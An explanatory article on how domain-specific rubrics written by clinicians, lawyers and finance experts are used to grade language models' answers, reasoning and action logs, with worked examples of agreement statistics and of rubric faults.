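# Domain-specific rubrics for auditing the reasoning and outputs of language models

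## What a rubric audit examines

A rubric is a set of explicit criteria, often weighted, for grading a piece of work. Teachers have long used rubrics to mark essays, and since about 2023 researchers have also used them to grade large language models, the systems behind chatbots. Since 2025, doctors, lawyers and finance professionals have written many of the criteria. A domain-specific rubric is based on the standards of one profession, such as a clinical guideline, a statute or a rule of financial practice. An audit with such a rubric can examine both a model's conclusions and the reasoning behind them.

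A hospital reviewer may want to know whether a patient in intensive care developed acute kidney injury, a sudden loss of kidney function, within 48 hours of a CT scan. *CliniCARE-Bench* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) puts this question to AI agents (language models that can use tools) with access to real, anonymized hospital records. The answer depends on creatinine, a waste product that builds up in the blood when the kidneys fail. The patient counts as injured if any value in those 48 hours is at least 0.3 mg/dL above the patient's baseline or at least 1.5 times the baseline. An agent may answer yes, no, that the record lacks the necessary data, or that the data are there but do not support a single medical reading, as with a patient on long-term dialysis.

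Suppose the baseline is 0.9 and the record holds two values from after the scan, 1.0 at twelve hours and 1.3 at forty. The correct answer is yes. One agent finds both values, compares the higher one with the baseline and answers yes. Another never opens the laboratory results and answers yes because it finds a billing code for kidney injury. That code could refer to an injury from before the scan, so the second agent was right by luck. Someone who sees only the answers can't tell which agent checked the values.

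An auditor can grade up to three things. The output is the final answer, report or document that the model delivers to its user. The reasoning trace is the intermediate reasoning that the model writes before the output. The action log is the record of what the model did, such as searches, retrievals and calculations. In the kidney case, the log shows that the model never requested laboratory results.

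Other faults do not show up in a log. *MedPRMBench* (2026), a benchmark for models that grade medical reasoning step by step, includes a trace that fails to check the patient's current kidney function, last measured three months earlier, or any past reaction to contrast dye. The later steps proceed without this information. Lu, Xu and Kankanhalli (2025), in *Reasoning LLMs are Wandering Solution Explorers*, describe traces whose final answer contradicts the reasoning above it. They explain that traces are hard to grade because many tasks have no standard procedure, a model can word the same step in many ways, and nobody can specify the best route for most real problems. They therefore set computational tasks with known procedures, such as factoring a number into primes, and made the models write each step in a fixed notation that a simple program could check. Clinical or legal reasoning does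 not fit into such a notation, so auditors in those fields need criteria in ordinary language and a grader who can interpret them.

Auditing a model's reasoning also requires access to the full trace. Some developers show users only a summary of the reasoning, or none of it, so outsiders cannot audit it. Chatrath and colleagues grade the final report and the action log, and do not try to score the model's private reasoning. Even a complete trace may not be faithful, meaning that the written reasoning may not reflect what produced the answer.

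### Kinds of rubric

A criterion is one item of a rubric, usually a statement that a grader marks as met or not met. The grader can be a human expert, but in large audits it is more often a language model, called a judge.

Chen, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria*, sort rubrics by how finely they divide quality. A holistic rubric gives one overall judgment, an analytic rubric gives a separate score for each of several dimensions, and an atomic rubric breaks the assessment into yes-or-no decisions. They regard the holistic kind more as a forerunner of the rubric than as a full example. Many education specialists use a stricter definition, reserving the word for a grid that describes weak, middling and good work on each criterion, and would call an atomic rubric a checklist.

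Two further distinctions are independent of this one. A generic rubric is written for a whole type of task, and an instance-specific rubric for one task or case. An output rubric covers only what the model delivers, while a process rubric covers the reasoning trace or the action log. A single criterion can therefore be atomic, instance-specific and about process. Criteria of each kind for the kidney case might read as follows.

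| Kind of rubric | Example criterion |
|---|---|
| Holistic | Overall quality of the chart review, from 1 to 10 |
| Analytic | Use of evidence, from 1 (no records cited) to 5 (a record cited for every claim) |
| Atomic | The report gives the time of the scan |
| Generic | The report cites a source for each laboratory value |
| Instance-specific | The report identifies 0.9 mg/dL as the baseline |
| Output | The verdict is yes |
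| Process | The agent retrieved every creatinine value from the 48 hours, not only the first |

A criterion can also describe a fault, such as "inferred the injury from a billing code alone". This is a negative criterion, and it subtracts points when the fault is present.

Some rubrics fall between generic and instance-specific. Chatrath and colleagues, for example, use one process rubric for each type of clinical question and apply it unchanged to thirty patients. Choosing how finely to score each item also involves a tradeoff. Graders agree more often on yes-or-no items than on finer scales, but Nagl (2026) points out in *SoK*, a review of methods for grading written legal answers, that part of this agreement comes from discarding information. Two graders who both mark "cites the relevant statute" as met may disagree widely about how well the answer used it.

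### Why graders turned to rubrics

Unlike a multiple-choice exam, a legal opinion or a discharge summary has no answer key, because no key could list every acceptable version. Two law students can reach opposite conclusions on the same facts and both deserve a good mark if they argue well.

Researchers long worked around the missing key by measuring how much a text resembles a reference. ROUGE, the best-known such metric, counts the words and phrases the two texts share. It tracks quality poorly. On *SummEval*, a collection of machine-written summaries with human ratings, *Is ChatGPT a Good NLG Evaluator?* (2023) reports average rank correlations of only about .15 to .18 between ROUGE and the human ratings, where 1 means an identical order and 0 no relation. For legal summaries, Nagl's review gives correlations with expert scores of .13 to .21 for ROUGE and .07 for BERTScore, a metric meant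 to capture similar meaning behind different words. In another study in the review, the model with the highest ROUGE score on case-law analyses also produced the most unsupported citations. ROUGE rewards copying from the reference and gives a lower score to a sound argument that takes an unexpected route, because the wording differs. It does correlate well with human ratings when the raters also scored summaries by their likeness to a reference.

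Exam accuracy also reveals little about how a model reached its answers. Chatrath and colleagues cite earlier work in which models did substantially worse on medical multiple-choice questions when "none of the above" replaced a familiar option, so some of the original accuracy probably came from patterns in the options. Skill at choosing an answer also doesn't reliably carry over to writing one. In an experiment that Nagl cites, help from OpenAI's GPT-4 raised law students' results by 29 percentile points on multiple-choice questions but did not improve their essays. Newer models write far better than GPT-4, but the two formats still test different things.

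A rubric avoids some of these problems. It lets a grader credit an argument regardless of its wording, accept more than one defensible result, and assess a step in a log as easily as a final paragraph. However, somebody has to decide what deserves credit, and experts do not always agree.

### From essay marking to expert-written rubrics

The history of rubrics starts with disagreement between readers. *Factors in Judgments of Writing Ability* (Diederich, French and Carlton, 1961) collected grades on 300 papers by college freshmen from 53 readers in six fields, including English teachers, scientists, lawyers and business executives. The readers had no common standard. On a nine-grade scale, 94% of the papers received at least seven different grades, and no paper received fewer than five. The median correlation between two readers was .31. More than half of the variation was random or reflected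 one reader's personal taste, but five "schools of thought" about what makes writing good accounted for much of the rest.

According to *An assessment beach read* (Suskie, 2015), Diederich had by 1974 turned the five factors into a rating slip with eight criteria, from ideas and organization to spelling and handwriting, with double weight for ideas and organization. Descriptions of high, middle and low work for each criterion followed, and Suskie considers the result the first analytic rubric. In a 1977 collection on evaluating writing, Richard Lloyd-Jones used the word "rubric" for a five-point guide that teachers today would call holistic.

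Language models became practical graders in 2023. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) compared GPT-4's preferences between chatbot answers with those of human experts. Excluding ties, GPT-4 agreed with the experts 85% of the time, compared with 81% agreement among the experts themselves. GPT-4's agreement with the experts rose from 70% for models of similar quality to nearly 100% for models that differed widely in quality. Chen and colleagues class this kind of judging as holistic. G-Eval, also from 2023, had the judge score general dimensions such as coherence one by one.

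General criteria worked poorly in professional domains. Nagl cites a G-Eval-style judge whose correctness scores correlated with those of legal experts at .02 to .08. Another judge with general criteria did much better on German case solutions, with a correlation of .76, but it also had a reference solution to each case. On this evidence, the weaker judge lacked knowledge of the particular task.

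Specialists began to supply that knowledge on a large scale in 2025. Physicians wrote the criteria for HealthBench, a set of health conversations, and experts in law and finance did the same for PRBench. Nagl finds that the leading legal benchmarks have since adopted the same design, in which an expert writes or seeds a rubric for each task and a language model applies it. Process grading developed in parallel, first in mathematics, where researchers were already scoring single steps of a solution in 2023. *CliniCARE-Bench* combines expert rubrics with process grading, using clinicians' criteria for how an agent should search a patient's record.

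### How to read the agreement figures

Claims that a judge "agrees with experts" rest on a few statistics, and the choice of statistic can make the agreement look much stronger or weaker. Suppose a physician and a judge each mark the same 100 criteria, with these results.

| | Physician: met | Physician: not met |
|---|---|---|
| Judge: met | 75 | 10 |
| Judge: not met | 5 | 10 |

Percentage agreement is the share of criteria on which the two give the same mark, here 75 plus 10 out of 100, or 85%. A judge that answered "met" every time without reading anything would still score 80%, because the physician marked 80 of the 100 criteria as met.

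Cohen's kappa corrects for agreement expected by chance. The physician says "met" 80% of the time and the judge 85% of the time. If they marked at those rates without regard to the work, both would say "met" on 68% of the criteria (.80 × .85) and both "not met" on 3% (.20 × .15), for a chance agreement of 71%. They actually agreed on 85%, which is 14 points above chance out of a possible 29, so kappa is 14/29, or .48. Perfect agreement gives a kappa of 1, and a judge that always answers "met" gets 0.

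Two clinicians who each reviewed the same 25 cases for Chatrath and colleagues chose the same verdict 80% of the time, with a kappa of .69. Their raw agreement is lower than in the example, but their kappa is higher because two people agree by chance less often when there are four possible verdicts. Kappa can also be misleadingly low when nearly every item deserves the same mark, because chance agreement is then so high that a few disagreements lower kappa sharply.

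Macro-F1 is the average of a grader's or model's F1 scores on each label, with every label weighted equally. F1 combines precision (how often the grader is right when it uses the label) with recall (how many of the items that deserve the label it finds). In the example, the judge used "not met" 15 times and was right 10 times, so it found 10 of the 20 items the physician had marked "not met". That gives an F1 of .57, against .91 for "met", and a macro-F1 of .74. The gap between the 85% accuracy and the .74 macro-F1 matters to an auditor because the rare label is often the one that marks a fault. In *CliniCARE-Bench*, all sixteen systems have a macro-F1 below their accuracy because they do worst on the two indeterminate verdicts, which are less common.

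For grades on a numerical scale, researchers often report the intraclass correlation. It is roughly the share of the variation in grades that comes from real differences between the pieces of work. Say one examiner gives three essays 10, 12 and 14 points and another gives them 12, 14 and 16. The essays' average grades are 11, 13 and 15, with a variance of 4. The examiners' own averages are 12 and 14, with a variance of 2. Nothing else varies, so the intraclass correlation is 4/(4 + 2), or .67. (Some versions of the statistic ignore differences in strictness and would give 1 here, so it matters which one a study used.)

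Reliability also depends on the number of graders. In a 1968 study that Nagl describes, 17 American law professors graded the same essays without a scoring guide. The reliability was .58 for a single professor and .96 for the average of all 17, because individual quirks cancel out in an average. Matching a panel's average is therefore a different test for a judge than matching a single expert.

Rank correlation measures only how closely two orderings agree. Spearman's version runs from 1 for the same order to −1 for the reverse. If experts rank four models A, B, C, D and a judge ranks them A, B, D, C, the correlation is .8. The sign depends on whether higher numbers mean better performance on both measures. Chatrath and colleagues report −.94 between systems' overall accuracy and their average rank across clinical questions, which is a close match because rank 1 is the best.

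The two examiners above have a rank correlation of 1, although one always grades two points higher. Nagl makes the same point with a judge that sets every grade three points too high. It would still rank the candidates perfectly but would pass some who should have failed.

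## How specialists write and check the criteria

Agreement figures measure how consistently graders apply a rubric, but they are weak evidence that its criteria are the right ones. Whether the criteria are right depends on who wrote them, what the writers worked from and who checked the result. *PRBench* (Akyürek, Gosai et al., 2025) describes all three for a benchmark of 1,100 questions in finance and law.

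### From a client's question to a rubric

The PRBench team at the data company Scale AI recruited 182 professionals after checking their résumés and testing them. The lawyers all had a JD (the standard American law degree) or its equivalent abroad. Finance contributors needed a master's degree, the CFA qualification for investment analysts, or at least six years of experience.

Experts wrote questions only on topics they knew. Each question had to be something they or their colleagues would want answered, or something a client had sent them, and the team discouraged exam-style questions. About a quarter of the finance questions and nearly half of the legal ones are written from a layperson's point of view. For roughly 30% of the tasks, the expert first built up the facts in a conversation of up to ten turns with a chatbot. The team also encouraged experts to hint at the relevant country or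 state, because graders would otherwise have to guess which law applies and might guess differently.

The expert then wrote 10 to 30 criteria for the model's final answer, following five rules:

- Each criterion is itself correct and precise.
- The criteria do not repeat one another, and together they cover everything a perfect answer would contain.
- Each criterion tests one thing only.
- Each criterion is either true or false of an answer, and most readers would agree which.
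- Each criterion contains all the information a grader needs.

The last rule excludes an item such as "gives the correct deadline for the appeal", because only someone who already knows the deadline could apply it. "States that the appeal is due within 30 days of the judgment" would satisfy the rule.

For each criterion, the expert chose one of six levels of importance, then a whole-number weight within that level. The team had experts choose the level first to make the weights more consistent.

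| Level | Weight | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Critically important | +8 to +10 | The answer is inadequate without it |
| Important | +4 to +7 | Makes the answer clearly better, but an answer can be acceptable without it |
| Slightly important | +1 to +3 | A useful extra |
| Slightly detrimental | −1 to −3 | A small error or digression |
| Detrimental | −4 to −7 | A serious error in an otherwise valid answer |
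| Critically detrimental | −8 to −10 | Makes the answer invalid, harmful or unethical |

A negative criterion might penalize an answer for discussing an irrelevant section of the tax code. Each criterion belongs to a category, such as legal accuracy or practical utility.

A second expert in the field reviewed and edited each rubric, and the team ran an automated check for breaches of the rules and read a random sample. Finally, experts who had not written the tasks marked each criterion "agree" or "disagree" according to whether it was well constructed, accurate and relevant. They agreed with 93.9% of the criteria.

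The 93.9% figure is a rate of endorsement, with no correction for chance. Reviewers saw criteria that one colleague had written and another had edited, and it is easier to approve such a criterion than to arrive at it independently. The review also does not measure how many important criteria are missing. Even at 93.9%, a typical PRBench rubric of 16 or 17 criteria would contain about one that another specialist rejects. Experts can also endorse a criterion but apply it differently. When two experts graded answers with the finished criteria, their kappa was only .59.

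The best of the 20 models tested scored .51 in finance and .50 in law, where 1 means earning every available point and no penalties. On a harder subset, GPT-5 or GPT-5 Pro led, with top scores of .39 and .37. The team chose that subset because the same models averaged low scores on it, so some of the drop is due to the selection. All these models date from 2025 or earlier, so the scores are a baseline, not a measure of what current models can do. Akyürek and colleagues also report that models often reached correct conclusions through incomplete or opaque reasoning.

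### Finding and repairing faults

Suppose the first draft of a rubric for the kidney case contains a single ten-point item, "The report assesses kidney function clearly and accurately." One grader might give ten points to a report that reaches the right verdict from the wrong laboratory value, and another might give it none. "Clearly" has no fixed meaning, and "accurately" leaves the grader to find the right values. A better version would use separate criteria:

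- The report gives the baseline creatinine as 0.9 mg/dL (+4).
- The report gives the highest creatinine in the 48 hours after the scan as 1.3 mg/dL (+6).
- The report states that the rise of 0.4 exceeds the threshold of 0.3 (+6).
- The report concludes that the patient developed acute kidney injury (+9).
- The report claims that creatinine reached 1.5 times the baseline (−5).

The last item catches a plausible mistake. One and a half times 0.9 is 1.35, so this patient qualifies only through the absolute rise.

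RIFT is the most detailed taxonomy of such rubric faults. Three experts criticized rubrics in their own words, a language model grouped their complaints into candidate faults, and the experts revised the list over four rounds covering 85 rubrics. The original version had eight faults. *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment* (Aich, Qi and colleagues, 2026) later expanded it to nine by separating "misaligned" from "rigid", dropping "low-signal" and adding badly set weights. The table shows how each fault might appear in the kidney rubric.

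| Fault | Example |
|---|---|
| Subjective | "The report is thorough" |
| Non-atomic | One item for the baseline, the highest value and the time of the scan together |
| Ungrounded | "The creatinine values are correct", with no values supplied |
| Misaligned | "The report recommends a treatment", which nobody asked for |
| Rigid | "The report presents the values in a table" |
| Missing criterion | No item covers the verdict |
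| Redundant | Two items reward the same statement in different words |
| Hackable | Points for citing at least ten records, relevant or not |
| Low-signal | Good and bad reports earn nearly the same score |
| Miscalibrated weights | Five points for clear headings and one for the verdict |

Experts make these mistakes too, even when they have explicit rules to follow. In a PRBench task about keeping a bank's liquid assets above the legal minimum during a market shock, one ten-point criterion requires the answer to name four steps. An answer that names only three earns no points for it. Two of the steps, borrowing against collateral and upgrading the collateral, also earn points under other criteria in the same rubric, so some of the content is counted twice.

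Dixit and Hosseini (2026), in *Are We Grading Properly?*, measured how much bundling several requirements into one criterion affects scores in rubrics written by physicians. They split each bundled criterion into parts worth equal points and had the same judge regrade the same answers. For example, if an eight-point criterion requires all four of its parts and an answer meets three, the answer earns nothing before the split and six points after it. If the criterion requires at least one part and the answer meets one, the score falls from eight points to two.

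On HealthBench Professional, a set of conversations between clinicians and chatbots, splitting the "at least one" items lowered scores by 8 to 16 percentage points in the conversations that contained them. Splitting the "all of" items raised scores by about 19 points in the conversations affected. Because most conversations had neither kind of item and the two effects partly offset each other, the overall scores of six models fell by no more than 3 points and their ranking stayed the same. Bundling therefore matters more to an auditor who reads a score as a pass or fail than to one who only compares models. Dixit and Hosseini caution that a rubric's author may have bundled the options intentionally. For example, if any one of three drugs would be suitable, splitting the item penalizes a correct answer that names only one.

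Language models cannot yet reliably identify faults in rubrics. Aich and colleagues planted known faults in 60 expert rubrics and asked Claude Opus 4.8 to name the fault or say there was none. It was right 57% of the time and recognized only 18% of the intact rubrics as fault-free. When it called a rubric misaligned, it was wrong two times out of three. A statistical classifier identified 75% of the planted faults, but it compared each damaged rubric with the intact original, which an auditor would not have.

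These results cast doubt on GPT-5.4's inspection of HealthBench Professional, which flagged 65% of the physicians' criteria as misaligned or rigid and 30% as non-atomic. Across five models that Dixit and Hosseini used as inspectors, the share flagged as non-atomic ranged from 11% to 30%, and average pairwise kappa was at most .30 for any fault. The figures show that models disagree about what a faulty criterion is, but they are much weaker evidence of how many of the physicians' criteria are faulty.

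Weights are harder to check, because a rubric can give the most points to the wrong criteria even when every criterion is well written. Aich and colleagues use the content validity ratio, a measure from 1975. If *n* of *N* experts call a criterion essential, its ratio is (*n* − *N*/2)/(*N*/2). With five experts, a criterion that four call essential scores (4 − 2.5)/2.5, or .6, and one that a single expert calls essential scores −.6. The rank correlation between these ratios and the weights shows whether criteria that more experts call essential carry more points.

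Across 48 expert-written rubrics, the correlation between an item's points and how essential a panel judged it to be averaged only about .2. In ten of the rubrics it was negative, meaning that items judged less essential tended to get more points. However, the panel consisted of five specialists played by GPT-5.5, which may have misjudged what the work requires in some of those ten cases.

### Documents, interviews and drafts

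An expert who writes a rubric from memory can easily leave out standards so familiar that nobody states them. For *FinProBench*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) looked for these standards in finished work. For each of 57 roles in China's financial industry, such as credit rating analyst or fund manager, they collected at least 20 documents written by people in that role or a close equivalent. They excluded companies' annual reports because investor-relations departments, not analysts, write them.

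A language model lists the structure, evidence and conventions in each document, and a standard is kept only if it appears in at least 60% of them. For example, brokers' research reports always discuss risks, so a rubric for such a report can require this even when the task prompt does not mention it. The model then turns these standards into criteria with a definite test, such as whether the parts of a breakdown of investment performance add up to within 0.3 percentage points of the total.

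Each draft rubric must pass three gates:

1. Automated checks confirm, among other things, that every explicit requirement in the prompt has a criterion and that the criteria overlap little.
2. Evaluators apply the rubric to a professional's document and to weaker or model-written versions, to see whether it picks up real differences in quality.
3. Two evaluators score the same document independently, and their kappa must reach .75.

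A rubric that fails is redrafted. The evaluators can be experts, but Wang and colleagues used language models in their experiments and had no independent practitioners annotate the results. The 60% rule also selects what is common, which may include bad habits. When Wang and colleagues graded professionals' documents with rubrics drawn from other documents of the same type, the average was 73.7 out of 100, compared with about 70 for three AI agents. Either the professionals' work had real gaps or the rubrics give points for things that good work doesn't need. Only practitioners could determine which explanation is right.

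Interviews can bring out reasons that a finished document leaves unstated. *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (Goldfarb, Hall and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company Forum AI spent several hundred hours interviewing senior practitioners, including hospital leaders and former intelligence directors. The interviewers showed them actual AI outputs and asked which details had shaped their judgment and what would have changed it. A small internal group looked for patterns across the transcripts and drafted standards. Other experts then applied the standards to examples, and the group revised the wording where those experts kept disagreeing. This is the company's own account. The published test covers only AI answers about the news, so it is unclear how well the method works for medicine or finance.

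In a mixed approach, models draft the criteria and specialists review them. In *MedDialogRubrics*, Gong, Fang and colleagues (2026) built more than 60,000 criteria this way for 5,200 invented patients. Most of the criteria are questions that a competent doctor must ask. One model drafts criteria from clinical guidelines, another scores the draft, and a further check tests whether it covers the warning signs listed in the guidelines. Drafts that fail go back for revision, and clinicians review, filter and annotate those that pass.

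The first version of a rubric usually needs work, whatever its source. *Office Comprehension Benchmark* (Shaik, Gomes and colleagues, 2026), which tests how well AI systems understand Word, Excel and PowerPoint files, has 5,414 criteria for 120 professional questions. Some rubric writers derived their criteria from a reference answer and others worked independently of it, so that the benchmark would not depend on one way of writing rubrics. A reviewer who had written neither the question nor the rubric then checked the result.

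The experts' answers were reliably correct, but their criteria took several rounds to become usable. Shaik and colleagues kept finding criteria that were duplicate, compound, ambiguous or overly broad, and some that only restated the question. A reviewer can split compound criteria, merge duplicates, reword ambiguous ones and delete those that any answer would satisfy.

Wang and colleagues estimate that an expert needs about 4 hours to write one task's rubric from scratch. Once a role has a general rubric, a new task can take 60 to 70% of its criteria from it, which cuts the time to about 35 minutes. PRBench's 1,100 rubrics would probably take less than 4 hours each, because they average about 18 criteria, while the *FinProBench* rubrics have a median of 43. At the same pace per criterion, PRBench's 19,356 criteria would take about 1,800 hours, or roughly a year of one person's full-time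 work.

### Expert against generated criteria

A language model can write a rubric in seconds, which would save experts a lot of time if its criteria were as good as theirs. *RubricBench* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 1,147 pairs of answers to general requests, including chat, coding and science. Human annotators had marked the better answer in each pair. A judge had to pick it with no rubric, with a rubric it wrote itself, or with one that human experts wrote from the request alone.

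| Judge | No rubric | Own rubric | Human rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 40.2% | 46.7% | 73.4% |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 38.8% | 57.8% | 84.9% |
| GPT-5.1 | 51.5% | 54.6% | 82.9% |
| Gemini-3-Pro | 57.3% | 60.4% | 82.5% |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 56.9% | 59.3% | 84.2% |

Seven model judges were 22 to 28 percentage points more accurate with human rubrics than with their own. They could apply good criteria but not come up with them. Using more compute to generate rubrics did not help either. Gemini-3-Flash's accuracy stayed at about 57% however many rubrics it generated, but reached 75% with two human criteria per task and 85% with eight.

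One request was for the savings on 120,000 over 30 years, with no interest rate given. The human-written rubric rewarded asking for the rate. The generated rubric checked the arithmetic, so the judge preferred an answer that made up a rate of 3%.

The size of the gap partly reflects the choice of pairs. Zhang and colleagues looked for difficult pairs, such as those in which the worse answer was longer, better formatted or more confident, and human criteria would probably add less on ordinary ones. According to *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling* (2026), generated rubrics can also lower a judge's accuracy because they often miss important points, count the same quality several times or even reward the worse answer. The paper proposes breaking broad criteria into finer ones repeatedly, removing those that are redundant or reward the worse answer, and giving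 less weight to those that overlap.

Drawing criteria from real documents seems to help more in professions whose output is less public. Wang and colleagues had a model write criteria from the task prompt alone and counted how many standards from unseen professional documents they covered. For 30 roles whose documents are common online, such as research reports, the prompt-only criteria covered 89% of the standards, against 91% for criteria drawn from real documents. For 27 roles with specialized or internal documents, the prompt-only criteria covered 78%, against 99%. A model extracted the standards in both cases, so the test measures how well a rubric recovers the conventions of a document type, but not whether practitioners would endorse them.

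Newer models have not clearly closed the gap. In *RubricBench*, it was 22 points for Gemini-3-Pro and 25 for Qwen3.5-Plus, somewhat smaller than for the other judges. Evidence on later models comes from a different kind of test.

### Testing a rubric by editing answers

Researchers usually assess a generated rubric by how closely it resembles an expert one. They count criteria with similar meanings, or check whether the two rubrics rank the same answers similarly. The results depend heavily on how they make the comparison. In *Evaluating Rubric Generation with Interventional Transfer*, Skalnes, Price and colleagues (2026) found that a similarity score of about .5 fell to as low as .1 when a match required one criterion to logically imply the other.

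One proposed test of a generated rubric is to edit an answer and see whether its scores on that rubric and on an expert rubric both change. A model writes an answer, then changes it as little as possible until it passes every criterion in the generated rubric. A judge grades the new version with the expert rubric. The result is the net number of expert criteria gained, divided by the number the original answer failed. Suppose the original failed five expert criteria. If the edited answer passes two of those but fails one that the original passed, the net gain is one out of five, or 20%. The test can also be run in reverse, by editing the answer to fail the generated rubric.

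In October 2026, Skalnes and colleagues compared model-written rubrics with expert criteria on 105 HealthBench questions. GPT-5.6-Terra wrote the answers, and Qwen3.8-27B, Deepseek-V4-Flash and Opus-5 wrote the rubrics. Answers edited to fail a generated rubric lost 55 to 70% of the expert criteria they had passed, but those edited to pass one gained almost none of the criteria they had failed. Only the Opus-5 rubrics produced a statistically significant gain, of 11% of the failed criteria. The pattern was the same when most other models wrote the answers, though not with Sonnet 4.6 or Grok 4.20.

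A generated rubric may therefore help developers notice that a model's answers have become worse, but a developer who used it as a target would make little progress by the experts' standard. Even the first use needs some caution, because an answer that fails every item in a reasonable rubric is probably bad in general, so almost any other rubric would also show the decline.

The weak gains also do not prove that the experts' criteria are better. Editing answers to pass the expert rubric barely raised their scores on the generated ones, so each kind of rubric contains criteria the other lacks. *Rubricon* (2026), which presents a newer rubric generator, reviewed many expert-written rubrics for quality before using them as a standard of comparison. Where an expert rubric and a generated one differ, a clinician would have to decide whether each criterion matters to the patient.

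## Criteria for factuality, safety, structure and actionability

Most criteria that experts write test one of four qualities. Factuality is whether an output's statements are true and, where they concern the case, supported by the evidence in that case. Safety is whether the work avoids errors and omissions that could cause serious harm. Structure is whether the work is organized as the profession requires and its parts connect. Actionability is whether the intended user could act on the work as delivered.

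Benchmarks group their criteria under other names. Akyürek and colleagues use seven categories for finance and eight for law. Financial accuracy and legal accuracy fall under factuality, and risk disclosure falls under safety. "Process transparency and auditability" is mostly about structure, and "practical utility" is about actionability. Some categories don't fit a single quality. For example, "supplemental insight" covers relevant exceptions and defenses that the user did not ask about, and omitting one could make an answer dangerous or just less thorough. *PLAWBENCH* (Shi, Liu and colleagues, 2026) grades Chinese legal work on six dimensions, from identifying the facts to complying with professional norms.

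The table gives one criterion for each quality in each profession. Two are invented examples that continue the kidney case, and the rest are shortened from HealthBench, PRBench and *PLAWBENCH*, with their point values.

| | Medicine | Law | Finance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality | States that antibiotics do not treat viral infections (+7) | Cites *Glik v. Cunniffe*, a federal appeals case on recording the police (+10) | Gives the correct formula for a bank's liquidity ratio (+10) |
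| Safety | Recommends a double dose of warfarin, a blood thinner, after a missed one (−8) | Tells a client how to avoid leaving evidence (all points lost) | Names at least two payment cutoff times, such as the central bank's closing time (+6) |
| Structure | Compares the highest creatinine with the baseline before giving a verdict (invented) | Establishes that an image is a protected work before discussing infringement (+10) | States whether each step raises liquid assets or reduces outflows (+7) |
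| Actionability | Says when the ward should repeat the creatinine test (invented) | Suggests putting the arguments to the prosecutor before filing a motion to dismiss (+3) | Assigns each step to a role, such as the treasury desk or the risk team (+7) |

### Factuality

A statement can be true even if the source it cites does not support it. Suppose the kidney patient's baseline creatinine was 0.9 mg/dL. One report gives this value but cites a discharge letter that never mentions creatinine. Another gives 1.1 and cites a nurse's note that contains the same mistake. An auditor who only compares statements with their citations would fail the first report and pass the second, even though the first has the correct value.

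Legal citations can be wrong because the source is out of date. Shi and colleagues examined the errors of six leading models and found that five sometimes cited old or repealed versions of a law. Such a citation can match the statute word for word and still misstate the law in force. In *LIFESEARCH*, a benchmark for AI agents that write research reports from the web, Wang, Jin and colleagues (2026) saw agents use current figures when the question asked about an earlier period. Their sample criterion for factual accuracy therefore includes a date, stating that a subscription plan costs $20 a month "as of 30 June 2026".

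The evidence an auditor needs depends on the type of claim. *When Rubrics Fail* (2026) separates claims about medicine from claims about one patient. Outside sources can confirm that a creatinine rise of 0.3 within 48 hours counts as acute kidney injury, but only the patient's record can confirm that this patient's creatinine rose. Many sentences contain both types. For example, "Her creatinine rose by 0.4, so she has acute kidney injury" relies on an unstated general rule. The model that extracts the claims is instructed to write out any such rule in general form so that a checker can look it up.

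#### Splitting a text into claims

A long answer usually mixes true and false statements, so a single verdict on the whole reveals little. In the standard method, which FActScore introduced in 2023, a language model splits the text into atomic claims, each with one piece of information. A checker then compares each claim with a source, and the score is the share of claims it finds supported.

FActScore's method of extracting claims was specific to biographies. According to *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (2026), a later method called VeriScore improved on it by extracting only verifiable claims, which excludes advice and opinion, and by using the surrounding sentences to determine what words such as "this" refer to.

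Suppose a report contains these two sentences: "Creatinine rose from 0.9 to 1.3 within 48 hours of the scan. This meets the definition of acute kidney injury, because contrast dye can damage the kidneys." A model might extract four claims:

1. The patient's baseline creatinine was 0.9.
2. It reached 1.3 within 48 hours of the scan.
3. This rise meets the definition of acute kidney injury.
4. Contrast dye can damage the kidneys.

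All four claims are true, so the report would score 100%, but its reasoning is wrong. The rise meets the definition because it exceeds 0.3, whatever caused it. *MedSNIP* (2026) warns that when a model splits this kind of sentence ("A because B"), each part may be plausible even though the link between them is not. The paper recommends checking short passages as well as single claims.

Specialists can check how well a model splits text into claims. For *Can AI Agents Synthesize Scientific Conclusions in Health?* (2026), two doctors reviewed 469 claims that a model had extracted from 200 sentences, checking whether each claim was faithful to its sentence and contained only one piece of information. The paper describes the extraction as reliable. Models can also make mistakes when they check claims, and *MedSNIP* cites a study in which models with stronger reasoning wrongly marked correct medical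 text as false.

Other benchmarks adapt the method to their material. *MedProbeBench* (2026), which has models write clinical guidelines, links each claim to its own citation and merges repeated claims so that a model gets no extra credit for repetition. *AdversaRiskQA* (2026) applies claim splitting to answers in finance and law. Its questions contain false premises, such as the claim that phone companies must by law allow all speech. The model that extracts claims from the answers skips anything hedged or speculative.

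The share of correct claims also doesn't measure what an answer omits. An answer consisting of one true sentence scores 100%, and a cautious model can raise its share by making fewer claims. Physicians' criteria catch omissions because they list what an answer should contain.

#### Citations and accuracy in Google's AI Overviews

In *Does the Citation Matter?* (September 2026), Agnoli, Barna and colleagues tested whether well-supported answers also do better on physicians' criteria. They sent 3,611 health questions from HealthBench to Google and collected the AI Overviews, the generated summaries that appear above the search results. They graded the 3,474 usable overviews in two ways.

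The first test was whether the pages cited for a statement supported it. A classifier, a model trained to make this one judgment, found support for 47.1% of the 12,175 statements it could check. Human coders had judged 100 of the statements themselves, which showed how often the classifier was wrong. It recognized 76.1% of the supported statements (its sensitivity) and 90.9% of the unsupported ones (its specificity). A standard formula from medical screening uses these rates to correct the result:

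(observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1) = (.471 + .909 − 1) / (.761 + .909 − 1) = .567

The corrected estimate is about 57%, but the confidence interval is wide (45 to 69%) because the human sample was small. A further 21% of all statements in the overviews were factual but had no citation. In one example, a parent asked whether to call a doctor after a child bumped their head. The overview included advice to keep the child awake, which was not in any of the cited pages.

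For the second test, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 graded the overviews against the physicians' 41,180 criteria. The overviews earned 54.2% of the available points for accuracy. An overview's citation support rate was almost unrelated to its combined score for accuracy and completeness, with a rank correlation of .01, and .06 on short questions, which are closer to ordinary searches. Overviews without citations scored 40.4% on average and those with citations 39.2%, a difference well within chance.

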